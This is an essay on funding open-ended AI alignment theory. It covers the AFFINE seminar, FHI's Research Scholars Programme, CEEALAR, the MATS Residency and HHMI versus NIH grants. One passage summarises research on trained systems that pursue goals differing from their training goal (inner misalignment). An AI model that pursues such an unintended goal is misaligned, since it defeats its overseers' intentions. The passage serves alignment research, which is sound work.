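AFFINE, a seminar on aligning superintelligent AI, did not ask its participants to produce any research, whereas Iliad's residents and fellows have to finish with a research proposal. Thirty people spent 28 April to 28 May 2026 in a chateau at Hostačov, in the Czech countryside, studying the alignment problem and teaching it to one another.

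Mateusz Bagiński, a PIBBSS fellow in 2024 with a background in cognitive science, created the seminar. The other organisers included plex, who builds infrastructure for the AI safety community, and Julia Persson and Noa Hölzer of Orthogonal, the organisation Tamsin Leake founded after Refine. Most participants had some scientific or technical training, but their knowledge of alignment varied.

### The argument about incentives

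The organisers think alignment lacks basic concepts. In their view, nobody can yet state the central problems properly because nobody has a satisfactory account of what a mind, a value or a purpose is. They call the field "pre-paradigmatic", a term that goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn used "paradigm" for the shared framework that lets scientists agree on what counts as a problem and a solution, and "normal science" for work inside such a framework.

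The rest of the argument is about incentives. Funders and colleagues reward legible output, and most programmes for newcomers expect some within months. The organisers argue that in an unsettled field, newcomers can reliably meet that expectation only by accepting an existing framing early and doing normal science within it. Some people who could have done foundational work therefore end up on easier problems that matter less. The field makes steady progress where it already has formal tools but gains new ones very slowly.

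Some researchers have seen signs of this. Lucius Bushnaq wrote in the comments on AFFINE's funding proposal, *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), that MATS graduates often seemed not to have heard even the basic case for why alignment might be hard. Sandy Tanwisuth, who had worked with several AI safety organisations, felt that the pressure for measurable results had hurt their own research. Both supported the project. Nobody has counted how many newcomers change direction for this reason.

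The word "only" is too strong. Gabriel Weil produced a publishable paper through PIBBSS's short fellowship without accepting the field's framing, because he brought one from tort law. The argument fits recent graduates in mathematics or computer science better, since they have no other discipline's framing to import. Removing the pressure to conform may also not be enough, as Refine explicitly asked for new agendas and got none in three months. Even if the argument is right, it explains why new framings are scarce without showing that more of them would be worth the money.

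### Paying for it

In early 2026, AFFINE asked for $179,520 to run the seminar and up to $1,616,120 to follow it with an eleven-month fellowship for about ten of the participants. It promised no research. It aimed to increase the number of people who could make a serious attempt at the problem, explain it to governments without doing harm, and start sensible organisations once money became plentiful. The organisers also estimated how much of the project's full value each level of funding would achieve.

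| Funding | What it would pay for | Share of full value |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | Bagiński's work until larger funders decided | 6% |
| $130,000 | Not stated | 9% |
| $180,000 | The seminar | 44% |
| $240,000 | The seminar and a minimal fellowship | 70% |
| $1,616,000 | The seminar and a full fellowship | 100% |

The seminar's budget comes to about $6,000 for each of its thirty participants. This was not expensive, since Iliad gives each student on its four-week Intensive $5,000 for travel and housing alone. AFFINE provided rooms and food and had some money for travel, but stipends depended on further funding.

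The full fellowship would have cost much more. Excluding the seminar, it came to about $1.44 million, or $144,000 for each of ten fellows. That is roughly $13,000 a month per fellow, compared with PIBBSS's earlier figure of around $8,000 a month per affiliate.

The organisers estimated that the first $60,000 after the seminar would add 26 percentage points of value and the next $1.38 million only 30. By those estimates, a dollar spent on the minimal fellowship would add about twenty times as much value as a dollar spent expanding it to the full one. A commenter, Anton Makiievskyi, asked how one fellow could be worth nearly as much as the next nine. plex replied that the minimal version would support perhaps three to seven people on very small stipends at CEEALAR, a residence for researchers in England. He conceded that the estimate probably overstated what so little money could do.

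On 16 February the organisers announced that a private funder had covered the seminar. They have not published the funder's name or the amount. Bagiński's account on Manifund lists three donations to the project from the public, of $5,000, $500 and $50.

The organisers had posted the proposal partly so that a potential donor, probably the same one, could see what well-informed people thought of it. The comments therefore served as an informal review. The commenters knew the subject, and several could vouch for Bagiński or plex from working with them. But as a group they had a stake in the seminar, since at least six of them later mentored there.

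### What the commenters objected to

Almost all of these commenters wanted somebody to fund the seminar, including those who criticised the plan.

Johannes Mayer, who had tried to teach alignment research himself, saw no sign that the organisers knew how to make people good at it. He suspected that "deep technical engagement" meant reading existing work. In his view, a researcher in this field has to notice her own confusion, keep going when there is no obvious next step, and try new ways of looking at the problem until one helps. His students had avoided this. Some drifted to a tractable problem of little consequence, and others studied mathematics instead. He wrote that linear algebra may be hard to learn, but the learner knows what to do next.

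Bagiński answered that the organisers knew about these difficulties. He said the seminar and the first two months of the fellowship would focus on understanding the problem, including which lines of thought fail and why. Those who understood it best would be most likely to pick up Mayer's skills over the remaining months, though he did not expect most people to succeed. This teaching order is reasonable, but much of his answer to Mayer depends on the fellowship, which had no funding.

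Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who thinks theoretical work on agents can still make a lot of progress, disagreed with the organisers' selection criteria. They wanted people who had strong technical skills, were decent team players, and would care about saving the world if they thought extinction was likely. Ngo valued clear thinking above technical skill. He thought a preference for team players could exclude some of the most interesting candidates, and that people who set out to save the world tend to be worse at open-ended theory. He hoped participants would leave with a sense of why alignment is interesting, because believing a problem is extremely difficult doesn't help anyone think of promising directions.

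plex replied that he wanted to keep out only people who were recklessly disruptive or too sure of themselves to be curious. A disagreeable person who cared about the truth would be welcome. So would somebody with selfish reasons for wanting to survive, but he insisted on people who would act if they believed the danger was real, because he thought the atmosphere depended on it. MIRI's experience gives him some support, since the mathematicians who thought of their work as AI safety did better at its workshops. But they were working on problems that MIRI had already posed, and Ngo was talking about people who have to find their own.

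Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had spent about seven years on alignment at MIRI and had mentored Bagiński at PIBBSS, warned that the plan to have participants present what they had learned to one another could create a pressure to "publish or perish". He thought making the presentations optional would only lower the standard, and suggested changing what counts as a good presentation. A participant should get full credit for describing a basic question, how she had kept returning to it, and why the obvious answers did not satisfy her.

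He also wanted people to have time to think alone or in pairs, for instance on two-hour solitary walks, and to put more emphasis on trying to refute their own ideas. Nobody can yet run an experiment on a superintelligent system, so theorists have to supply much of the criticism themselves.

plex clarified that presentations would normally cover a topic from the organisers' list, which the participant had studied until she could teach it. Nobody had to present new research. That removed the pressure to discover something in a month, but participants could still feel a pressure to show how much they had learned.

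### Learning by teaching

Under the original plan, participants would rotate through small groups in the first week, settle into fixed groups of three to five in the second, work most intensely in the third, and give presentations in the fourth. Linda Linsefors, one of Refine's five participants and an experienced organiser of AI safety events, thought the fixed groups were a mistake, and plex also preferred flexible ones. He argued that the participants were mainly learning existing material and could learn something different from each new partner, whereas a small team benefits from staying together when it wants to push a single project forward.

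The final schedule had planned talks and workshops on four days a week and sessions proposed by participants on two more. Two mentors lived on site for the whole month, and others visited or spoke by video. Ihor Kendiukhov lectured on problems with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice. Abram Demski classified the forms of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it.

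Participants mostly taught each other. The organisers thought there were too few good mentors for thirty people, and that following a mentor discourages the independence a theorist needs. They built an app that collected reading material and let participants list the topics they could explain, so that others could find a teacher and arrange a session.

The teacher benefits too, because explaining an idea to a stranger tends to expose the parts the teacher has only memorised. The proposal cites research showing that people remember more when they teach one another, but remembering an existing theory is different from finding a new framing. Mistakes can also spread quickly among thirty newcomers if no expert is in the room. The organisers found the free time around whiteboards the most valuable part of the month and want fewer scheduled activities next time.

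The seminar required full-time attendance, which kept some people away. A parent of three young children, unable to live at the chateau for a month, asked under the call for applications about working full days there and spending nights with the family nearby. The organisers considered shorter stays and remote participation for exceptional applicants. *Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar* describes an influx of applications, after which the organisers added an online version that took five to ten hours a week, with talks and discussions but no mentored projects.

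### Participants who did not believe it

The organisers told participants that nobody would judge them on their output or on how many concepts they mastered. The participants did not believe this, and kept trying to work out what the organisers secretly wanted and provide it. One participant recalled that, about halfway through, the organisers called a compulsory meeting and told everyone to stop, because far too much effort was going into legible output.

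The participants had some grounds for suspicion. The call for applications said that, if the organisers could raise the money, they would choose about ten participants for the fellowship, partly on how well they worked with others. According to the proposal, Bagiński would continuously assess how the programme was going for each participant. He meant this to help them, but a participant who hoped for a fellowship place could hardly ignore it. The app may have made things worse by displaying who could explain what, which is easy to count. The mentors also included well-known researchers whose good opinion could matter later, even if the fellowship was never funded.

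The organisers eventually told participants that they were there to work on ambitious theory, not experiments or anything they could make much progress on in a month, and that they only had to look "in the right type of direction". The organisers believe this worked, citing the number of whiteboards people filled instead of writing or reading papers, but they admit that they can't measure it. Participants who were still trying to please the organisers would also have gone to the whiteboard, because they had just been told that this was what the organisers wanted.

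The episode suggests that even without a deadline, people keep the habits they bring from universities and companies, where somebody is nearly always judging them. It also bears out Benson-Tilsen's warning, although he had expected the pressure to come from the presentations.

### What participants thought afterwards

A month after the seminar, participants rated how strongly they would recommend it at an average of 9.1 out of 10. They rated its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem at 8.6, on their long-term productivity at 8 and on their mental state at 8.1. On average, they were still in touch with 7.3 people from the seminar and felt able to ask more than ten for a small favour, such as reading a draft. They had followed through on most of the plans they made there.

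The organisers give no response rate, which could matter. If 20 of the 30 replied and the other ten would have given a 6, the true average for recommending the seminar would be about 8.1, which is still good. The long-term productivity rating is weaker evidence because only a month had passed. The number of lasting contacts is more informative because it describes what people did, though people sharing a house for a month would make friends at almost any event.

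None of these figures measures whether anyone got closer to a new framing. The organisers thought it very likely that even the full year would end without any clearly promising results or directions, so a donor could not hold a lack of results against them. But they said they would be disappointed if they failed to produce people who deeply understood the problem. Outside researchers could test whether participants' understanding had deepened by interviewing them before and after the month, without knowing which interview was which. Refine at least asked established researchers to read its participants' work, but AFFINE has published only what participants said about themselves.

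Some participants wanted to work in policy or public communication, and the organisers at first thought admitting them was a flaw in a seminar on theory. These participants later surprised the organisers by reporting that the seminar had been much more useful to them than events about AI governance. The organisers now intend to admit such people on purpose, which serves their goal of explaining the problem to governments more than their goal of finding framings.

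About a month after the seminar ended, AFFINE still described a longer fellowship as something it would like to start. It was then requesting two months' pay at the minimum wage for Bagiński, Persson and Hölzer, so that they could prepare the next event and look for money. AFFINE received $10,000 for event preparation in the middle of the year. Bagiński has opened applications for a second month-long seminar, to be held in southern Portugal in January 2027.

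Benson-Tilsen had advised donors to pay for at least the minimal fellowship, because learning to approach the problem probably takes several years and a month's work could be wasted without further support. Participants who wanted to continue after May had to find that support elsewhere. The organisers did take up part of Mayer's criticism. They planned to study MIRI's workshops and John Wentworth's training at MATS, which Mayer had praised, and to teach exercises in which people propose a solution and then try to break it.

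### Will AI leave the framings to people?

The organisers make one argument that Shimi did not make for Refine in 2022. AI systems have become very good at well-specified problems whose answers are easy to check, such as programming and technical mathematics. Companies can keep improving them on such problems because correct answers provide a clear training signal, which better framings do not. The organisers therefore expect AI to take over more of the work within existing framings, and progress to depend on people who can find the right questions. Two years earlier, the AI researchers Owen interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) similarly expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

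Results in mathematics support the first half of the prediction. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found arrangements in which it grows faster than that. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that a later model had solved ten more major problems by August. One was whether finite permutations can approximate every group, a structure that describes symmetry. The model constructed groups that they cannot approximate, which are called non-sofic.

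The May result used known tools in an unexpected place. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new (*OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*). In August his colleague Noam Brown said that the company's latest model "isn't building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*.

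Both remarks are about the models that existed at the time, and later models may not have the same limits. But a new framing is different from a proof, even a proof full of new ideas.

For the unit distance problem and the open problems that followed, mathematicians had already defined the objects, posed the question and set the standard of success. The models only had to find an answer, so these results do not refute the organisers' claim.

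The Erdős result comes a little closer to challenging it. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood told Scientific American that people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. Finding a framing often begins with giving up an assumption the whole field shares, and here a model succeeded where such an assumption had probably held people back.

AI has done worse at research that depends on experiments. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

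These failures support the organisers' view less than they seem to. In both cases people had supplied the question, so the agents failed at working within a given framing, which the organisers expected AI to do well. The difficulty of checking an answer may explain the pattern better. A computer can check a formal proof easily and with certainty, but a training experiment costs money and gives a noisy result, and only an expert can say whether a paper has answered an open-ended question. Much alignment research is similarly hard to check, so for now people may still have to do more than supply the framings.

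Nobody seems to have tested the claim directly by giving a model an unsettled field and asking for a better way to state its problem. The test would be hard to score because experts would have to judge the proposed framing before anyone had used it. The same difficulty makes such work hard to fund.

If the organisers are right, a good framing becomes more valuable, because AI can quickly work out what follows from it. But a theorist can also use AI to find out within days that her framing is unproductive, and a donor could read the record of several failed attempts. It would then be easier to explore while producing work that donors can assess, which would reduce the need for a seminar with no required output.

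Timing is another difficulty. If it takes several years to learn to find framings, as Benson-Tilsen thinks, people who start now will be useful only if AI is still bad at it by then. Claims about what AI cannot do may soon be out of date. Brown included the word "yet" when he said in August that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success.

The organisers' other argument about AI, which depends less on such forecasts, is that people cannot easily evaluate intellectual work they could not do themselves. According to Scientific American, the Erdős result would have been less convincing if people had not cleaned up the model's work, which required mathematicians who understood it. If AI systems produce much of the coming research on alignment, somebody will have to notice when an impressive argument does not address the problem. A month of explaining the subject to sceptical fellow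 students could be good practice for that, even for participants who never find a framing of their own.

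## One to two years of protected time: Oxford, Blackpool and the MATS Residency

AFFINE had the money for only one month, but three other organisations have offered researchers stays that could last a year or more: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, one based in a former hotel in Blackpool, and MATS, whose first residents start in early 2027. They differ in what they pay, whom they admit, and how often they review whether a researcher may stay.

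### Two years at Oxford

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects, including the danger from very capable AI. It belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy and began with three years of funding. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) recalls that the small staff sometimes worked on less relevant subjects to pay the bills. Under a European Union grant for research on human enhancement, they tried to deliver the promised work while protecting some time for the questions they cared about.

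By 2018 the institute had large grants from Open Philanthropy with few conditions, and it started the Research Scholars Programme. The programme's director, the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, explained the idea in Times Higher Education's *Oxford career oasis gives scholars time to escape tunnel vision* (2021). Young academics end up working on well-known problems because these already come with grants, supervisors and colleagues who respect the work. Even important questions lack this support if nobody has taken them up.

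Scholars received a salary on a two-year contract. Applicants wrote up to 1,500 words listing questions they were curious about and project ideas, two of them in some detail. Scholars did not have to carry out anything they had proposed, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Research Scholars Programme*. The institute used the proposals to see how applicants thought. It advised people who already knew what they wanted to work on to consider a PhD instead.

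Most of a scholar's time was free. Four times a year, scholars could join a "project cycle" and work on one question for six weeks with a supervisor. In the second year they chose a larger project of three to six months, which was supposed to lead to something tangible. Each scholar met a personal adviser every fortnight and picked the members of an advisory board that reviewed their work every quarter.

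The first intake had nine scholars from about 150 applicants and the second had ten from about 250, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *What FHI’s Research Scholars Programme is like*. The institute planned to take eight in the third. One organiser recalled that the selection committee had not previously known just under half of the successful applicants, which is encouraging for a programme looking for new ideas in a small field.

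Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* records two grants totalling £1,298,023 in May 2020 to hire more scholars. If this money covered eight scholars for two years, it comes to about £81,000 per scholar per year, including any overheads.

### What the scholars said

About 11 of the first 19 scholars described their experience in 2020. The project manager who collected their answers warned that they were probably not representative.

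The scholars liked the freedom most and also struggled with it most. One had written a master's thesis in mathematics with little supervision and expected to cope. But the supervisor had chosen the theorem to prove, and it was always possible to determine whether a proof was valid. At Oxford the scholar could use any method from any discipline, and often couldn't tell whether a paper was good or when to change approach. Anyone doing open-ended theory is likely to face this problem, and money and time do not solve it.

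Some scholars also felt isolated. One of the few philosophers and a scholar in another field both missed having senior colleagues who knew their subjects. Another scholar gave fewer talks and attended fewer conferences than in the previous two years, because the programme gave scholars little reason to deal with anyone outside the institute. A different scholar complained about too many talks and seminars, especially in the first year. One concluded that the programme had helped their personal growth much more than their career or impact.

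### What they went on to do

The Future of Humanity Institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars* gives the plans of eight of the ten scholars who left in autumn 2020. Three had jobs at the institute. Chris van Merwijk joined its AI safety team, Cassidy Nelson was co-leading its biotechnology team, and Max Daniel went on to manage the scholars programme. Ozzie Gooen had a $200,000 grant to run a new organisation, the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute. Carina Prunkl, who had come from the philosophy of physics, took a postdoctoral post in the ethics of AI. The other three went to a policy research centre, a doctorate in machine learning and robotics, and a master's course in economics.

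These are good outcomes for people who arrived unsure what to do, but only van Merwijk's job was clearly in AI safety research. A donor interested mainly in such research would have paid for a lot of other work. The institute also lists 15 of the scholars' publications that it was proud of. Judging by the titles, three or four are theoretical AI safety research and five are about disease or biological weapons.

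One of the 15 did introduce a new framing. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by van Merwijk and four co-authors, considers what happens if training produces a system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. That goal may differ from the one people trained the system on, because they don't choose it directly. Similarly, evolution selected humans for having descendants, but humans invented contraception.

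The paper therefore divides alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means choosing a training goal that matches what people want, and inner alignment means ensuring that the system's own goal matches the training goal. A system could fail at inner alignment even if its designers had solved outer alignment. By 2021 another scholar, Lukas Finnveden, had used the term "outer aligned" in the title of a post.

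The paper came out in June 2019, about eight months after the first scholars arrived, and several of its authors worked elsewhere. The programme gave at least one author time to work on it, but two years can't have been necessary.

### The conflict with the university

The institute could spare its scholars the usual academic pressures, but it still faced them itself. According to Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director quoted in Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the faculty cared about well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute cared about ideas that could improve the world.

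By this time money was no longer the main constraint. Open Philanthropy had given the institute £13.3 million in 2018, then the largest donation in the faculty's history. According to Sandberg, much of it remained unspent because the faculty had little capacity to handle hiring and later stopped it. The freeze, which also covered fundraising, began in 2020. A third group of scholars was due to start in April 2021 and was apparently the last.

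Both sides were partly to blame. The institute's staff once counted 308 emails to get a small grant into their account after the funder and the university had approved it. The university complained that staff used Gmail and travelled without risk assessments, and the faculty paid the monthly charges on a guest's SIM card that nobody had cancelled. Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021. In his letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university. Sandberg also thinks the institute invested too little in that relationship.

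In January 2023 a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public. The university suspended him during an investigation and concluded in August that he did not hold racist views. Late that year the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Bostrom told Ough that the university said it closed the institute because it lacked the capacity to manage it, and denied that the email played a part.

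The institute's AI governance team had left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and continued as an independent organisation. The rest of the institute considered leaving too, but staff valued their connection with Oxford, which also had practical benefits for scholars, such as visas and a well-known name on a CV. A donor can fund two years of protected time, but an institution still has to employ the researchers on those terms, and this faculty would not do so even with £13.3 million in funding.

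### Room and board in Blackpool

CEEALAR, the Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research, has its own buildings and does not depend on a university. It began as the EA (effective altruism) Hotel after its founder, Greg Colbourn, bought a 17-bedroom hotel in the seaside town of Blackpool for £130,000. The announcement, *EA Hotel with free accommodation and board for two years*, estimated living costs at £5,700 per person per year. Rent was only about £45 a month of this because property in Blackpool was cheap.

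The EA Hotel later reported a budget of £6,000 per resident per year, with about 20 people in the house. That paid for a room, food, housekeeping and a small stipend. Residents talked with the management once a week about how their work was going.

The cost is probably higher now. Open Charities' *Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research* lists the charity's income and spending.

| Year to 31 October | Income | Spending |
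|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £214,224 | £211,632 |
| 2022 | £154,646 | £132,763 |
| 2023 | £184,507 | £196,162 |
| 2024 | £284,498 | £165,577 |

The cost per resident in the last of these years was about £11,000 if an average of 15 people lived there, or about £16,600 if only ten did. The higher figure is possible because occupancy was just 56%, against a target of 80%, according to CEEALAR's *Annual Report 2023/24* (2024). Leaving rooms empty saves little because most of the costs are fixed. CEEALAR's *Annual Report 2022/23* (2023) shows £83,469 for wages and about £44,000 for energy and repairs, but only £2,994 for stipends.

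Applying to CEEALAR takes less than an hour and requires no credentials. Applicants should know what they are working on and why it matters, and be able to manage without much structure. CEEALAR asks residents to pay between £0 and £900 a month, and gives some a stipend for other costs, depending on need.

CEEALAR no longer offers two years of free board. A resident now gets up to six weeks at first and can then extend by up to three months at a time, to a maximum of a year. For each extension, staff consider the resident's progress, contribution to the community and fit with CEEALAR's strategy. This is sensible for a charity that has few rooms and admits people without credentials, but a theorist who is still looking for a question may have little progress to show after six weeks.

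### What came out of it, and who paid

CEEALAR hosted 60 people in 2023. Its *Celebrating 2023* reports that 80% of the former residents who answered a survey were working in effective altruism, most of them on AI safety. Those who had left the field were probably less likely to answer. The annual reports mention residents who later joined MATS and others who published work on AI safety. CEEALAR considers it appropriate for half its residents to go on to careers devoted to the public good, because many are at an early stage and still experimenting.

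Among organisations, CEEALAR thinks it plausibly had the largest counterfactual effect on ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps. The organisers of a British bootcamp met in Blackpool, and one of them later co-founded ML4Good as an organisation. This is a success in training newcomers, but none of these outcomes shows that anyone used the time to find a new framing.

CEEALAR's costs were low, but its funding was insecure. In October 2023 it had enough money for four months. A public appeal around the end of the year missed its target, and occupancy fell partly because funds were short. A large grant arrived in April 2024, and by October CEEALAR had a year's costs in reserve. In August 2025, after another large grant, it had enough money to last until about mid-2026. A charity that depends on occasional large grants would find it hard to promise anyone two years of support, even at £6,000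 a year.

When Attila Ujvari became executive director in 2025, CEEALAR announced that it would become more "outcome-driven" and grow from a residence into an incubator for research and new ventures. AFFINE, which had hoped to place some of its fellows in Blackpool, credited him with dramatically improving residents' outcomes, but gave no figures. More structure may well help people who struggle to organise themselves, as several of the Oxford scholars did, but it may also make CEEALAR less suitable for research with no clear outcome.

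### The MATS Residency

MATS is best known for its ten-week fellowship. Ryan Kidd had thought this was too short to develop researchers who link theory to experiment. In August 2026 MATS announced a Residency of 6 to 24 months for up to 30 people a year.

The MATS Residency pays far better than CEEALAR. It offers $155,000 to $285,000 a year plus benefits, with no preset limit on computing, according to MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*. Residents spend at least a third of their time in offices in London, Berkeley or Washington. Salaries for 30 residents would total $4.65 million to $8.55 million a year. If MATS took 30 new residents each year and everyone stayed for two years, it would eventually have 60 at a time, and the salary total would double.

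Applicants choose one of three tracks, which MATS's *One program, three ways to contribute* describes in detail.

**Bridge** takes experienced people from other fields, as well as AI safety researchers who need more time or are waiting for a visa or a job opening. Newcomers to AI safety have an orientation week, then three weeks to rework a piece of their earlier work so that it addresses a specific threat from AI. Some PIBBSS fellows struggled to do something similar in a whole summer. MATS helps Bridge residents find their next job.

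**Anchor**, which MATS calls a "long-term home", is a research post of one to two years for people who want to develop their own agenda without doing a PhD or a postdoc. Residents write a research agenda in the first four weeks and get feedback on it within six. From the second 12-week block, each has a fellow resident to check in with every two weeks. After a year, those making strong progress have a formal assessment with outside reviewers to guide their second year.

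**Incubation** is for people founding a research agenda or an organisation. They arrive with a plan for the first 90 days, including what evidence would make them change course or stop. After the first block, two founders of AI safety organisations and someone with funding or evaluation experience assess what the team has built and learned. Anchor is a better fit for a researcher who wants to pursue a new agenda alone.

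MATS says that Timaeus and Simplex both emerged from its programmes, and it hopes Incubation will make such results more repeatable. Manifund also counts Timaeus among its successes, and PIBBSS supported the founder of Simplex. All three may have helped, so adding up the successes each programme reports would count some organisations two or three times.

### Unconventional outcomes and reviewable work

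MATS says that residents can take calculated risks "without fear of unconventional outcomes" and that every resident leaves with "a substantial body of reviewable work". These promises are compatible if a clear account of failure counts as reviewable work. A theorist who has tried three framings can write up why each one failed, which may save others from repeating the attempts. Benson-Tilsen had suggested a similar standard for presentations at AFFINE.

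The regular reviews make this harder. At the end of each block, residents submit a summary of their work, the evidence it has produced and their aims for the next block. A panel of MATS staff and advisers then looks for "reviewable evidence and demonstrated progress", according to MATS's *A program built around impact, held to a consistent standard*. A resident who stays two years would be reviewed about eight times. MATS calls its advisers "a resource, not a line of oversight", but their tasks may include recommending whether to continue a resident's support.

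MATS does not say how often it expects to withdraw support. Without knowing this, residents may well avoid taking risks, as AFFINE's participants did with much less at stake than a $155,000 salary.

Applicants also need a plan to get in. MATS's *Three intake windows. Rolling start dates* asks for two references, a sample of earlier work, and a description of the proposed work and its "theory of change" (how it would reduce the risk from AI). MATS is particularly interested in automating alignment research safely, evaluating and governing AI systems, and the safety of AI agents, but it invites other ideas too. A theorist without a question would still have much the same trouble here as with a proposal grant.

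Applications for the first intake closed on 31 October 2026, and MATS plans to make its final offers by the end of December. It will be at least a year before anyone can see how the panel treats a resident whose idea has failed.

### Choices the three programmes make

| | Oxford | CEEALAR | MATS Residency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Salary | Free or subsidised room and food, sometimes a stipend | $155,000–285,000 a year |
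| Intended for | Early-career researchers unsure what to work on | People with a relevant project, no credentials needed | Experienced researchers with a plan |
| Maximum stay | Two years | One year | Two years |
| Guidance | Adviser, and a board chosen by the scholar | Light | Panel of staff and advisers |
| First formal review that could affect support | At the end of the contract | After up to six weeks | Usually after 12 weeks |

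A theorist's time is protected only until the next funding decision. Oxford offered two years, while MATS may offer 12 weeks at a time and CEEALAR starts with six weeks. The best evidence on how much the length of this period matters comes from long appointments in the life sciences.

Oxford's scholars got frequent criticism, but from people who did not decide whether they kept their salaries. This seems a good arrangement for open-ended work, because scholars can admit to an adviser that an idea is failing without risking their income. The institute decided whether to keep people when their contracts ended. Sandberg estimates that it offered extensions to about 30% of the people it hired, which allowed it to take chances on unusual candidates. The drawback is that a scholar who is making no progress may continue for two years.

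MATS's lowest salary would support roughly ten people in Blackpool for a year. If good framings are rare and nobody can predict who will find them, ten cheap attempts may be better than one expensive one, but only if the ten people are nearly as good as the one. The AFFINE organiser plex expected a minimal fellowship in Blackpool to miss many of the best applicants, and a mathematician with a family and a mortgage can hardly accept a single room there. But someone with few alternatives may gain more from support than a researcher who could have got a good job in AI safety anyway. Higher pay also gives donors more reason to ask for evidence of progress.

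Choosing proven researchers reduces the risk of paying for two aimless years. It also favours people who already have a framing for their research, whom other funders can judge most easily. Of the three programmes, only Oxford's, which no longer exists, was designed for people who had not yet settled on a question.

MATS asks all applicants what they would do if they were not offered a place. If it later finds out what unsuccessful applicants did, it could begin to estimate the Residency's effect.

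## Long, flexible appointments in the life sciences: HHMI and NIH compared

American biologists have worked under both long appointments and short project grants for decades, so economists can compare the two. The best-known comparison, *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), followed investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private research charity, alongside similarly accomplished scientists with grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of health research. The HHMI investigators wrote many more highly cited papers. Advocates of funding "people, not projects" often rely on this result, and *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems*, a commentary on science philanthropy, still does. It is much less certain how much of the difference came from the terms of the appointment.

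### Two ways to pay a biologist

The standard NIH grant, the R01, is a proposal grant. According to *NIH Peer Review* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2012), R01s then averaged $1.7 million over three to five years, and about one application in five succeeded. Three members of an expert committee first scored each application, and the full committee then discussed and scored roughly the better half. NIH funded projects in order of score until the money ran out.

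Reviewers put so much weight on preliminary results that applicants had often finished two of their three aims before applying. Grants therefore partly rewarded research already done. Scientists had to compete again to renew a grant, and their funding stopped at once if they failed.

HHMI appointed scientists for five years and did not tie the money to a project. Investigators stayed at their universities, typically led groups of 10 to 25 people, and could move resources to a new idea when an old one failed. They received detailed feedback. HHMI usually renewed an appointment at least once. Investigators thought the first review was rather lax and that reviewers mainly wanted to see that they had started new projects with uncertain payoffs. The second review depended much more on results. Investigators who lost their appointments got two years of support to wind down.

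In practice, the difference between the two regimes was sometimes smaller. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, would almost certainly fail. NIH gave him the grant and advised him to drop the third project. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it anyway and within four years had strong evidence that it worked. When he applied for renewal, the reviewers wrote that they were glad he had not followed their advice. He later shared a Nobel prize for the work.

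Capecchi could take this risk because he had two respectable projects to list in his application and because NIH did not check his work each month. A theorist can't do the same if the doubtful project is their only one and their funder pays as milestones are met. Capecchi also said that his funding would have ended abruptly if he had failed.

### Why a longer horizon might help

Suppose a researcher has a safe line of work with an 80% chance of yielding one good result each year. She also has a new idea with a 15% chance of being right. If it is right, it yields three results every year. Otherwise it yields nothing, and she returns to the safe work after a year.

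Over two years, safe work yields 1.60 results on average. The new idea yields 0.15 × 6 = 0.90 from the chance that it is right, plus 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 from the year of safe work after it fails, for a total of 1.58, slightly less than safe work. Over three years, the new idea yields 2.71 results and safe work 2.40, because she has longer to benefit if the idea is right and more time for safe work if it is wrong.

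Now suppose the three years of funding end as soon as she has a year without a result. Safe work then yields 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ = 1.95, because a bad year could end the funding early. The new idea yields 0.15 × 9 = 1.35, because she can no longer return to safe work after a failure. A researcher who wants as many results as possible will therefore choose safe work.

The same arithmetic gives the lowest chance of success at which the new idea is worth trying.

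| Years of support | If she keeps her funding after a failure | If the first failure ends it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.4% | 24.0% |
| 3 | 10.8% | 21.7% |
| 5 | 6.8% | 17.9% |
| 7 | 4.9% | 15.1% |

In this example, continuing to fund a researcher after a failure does more to make a risky idea worth trying than adding years does. An idea with a 15% chance of success is worth trying with three years of secure funding, but not quite worth trying with seven years if the first failure ends the funding.

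The example also assumes that she learns within a year whether the idea works, which is optimistic for theory. If even a correct idea yields nothing in its first year, she can't tell until the end of the second. She then needs six years of secure funding before exploring is the better choice (4.97 versus 4.80).

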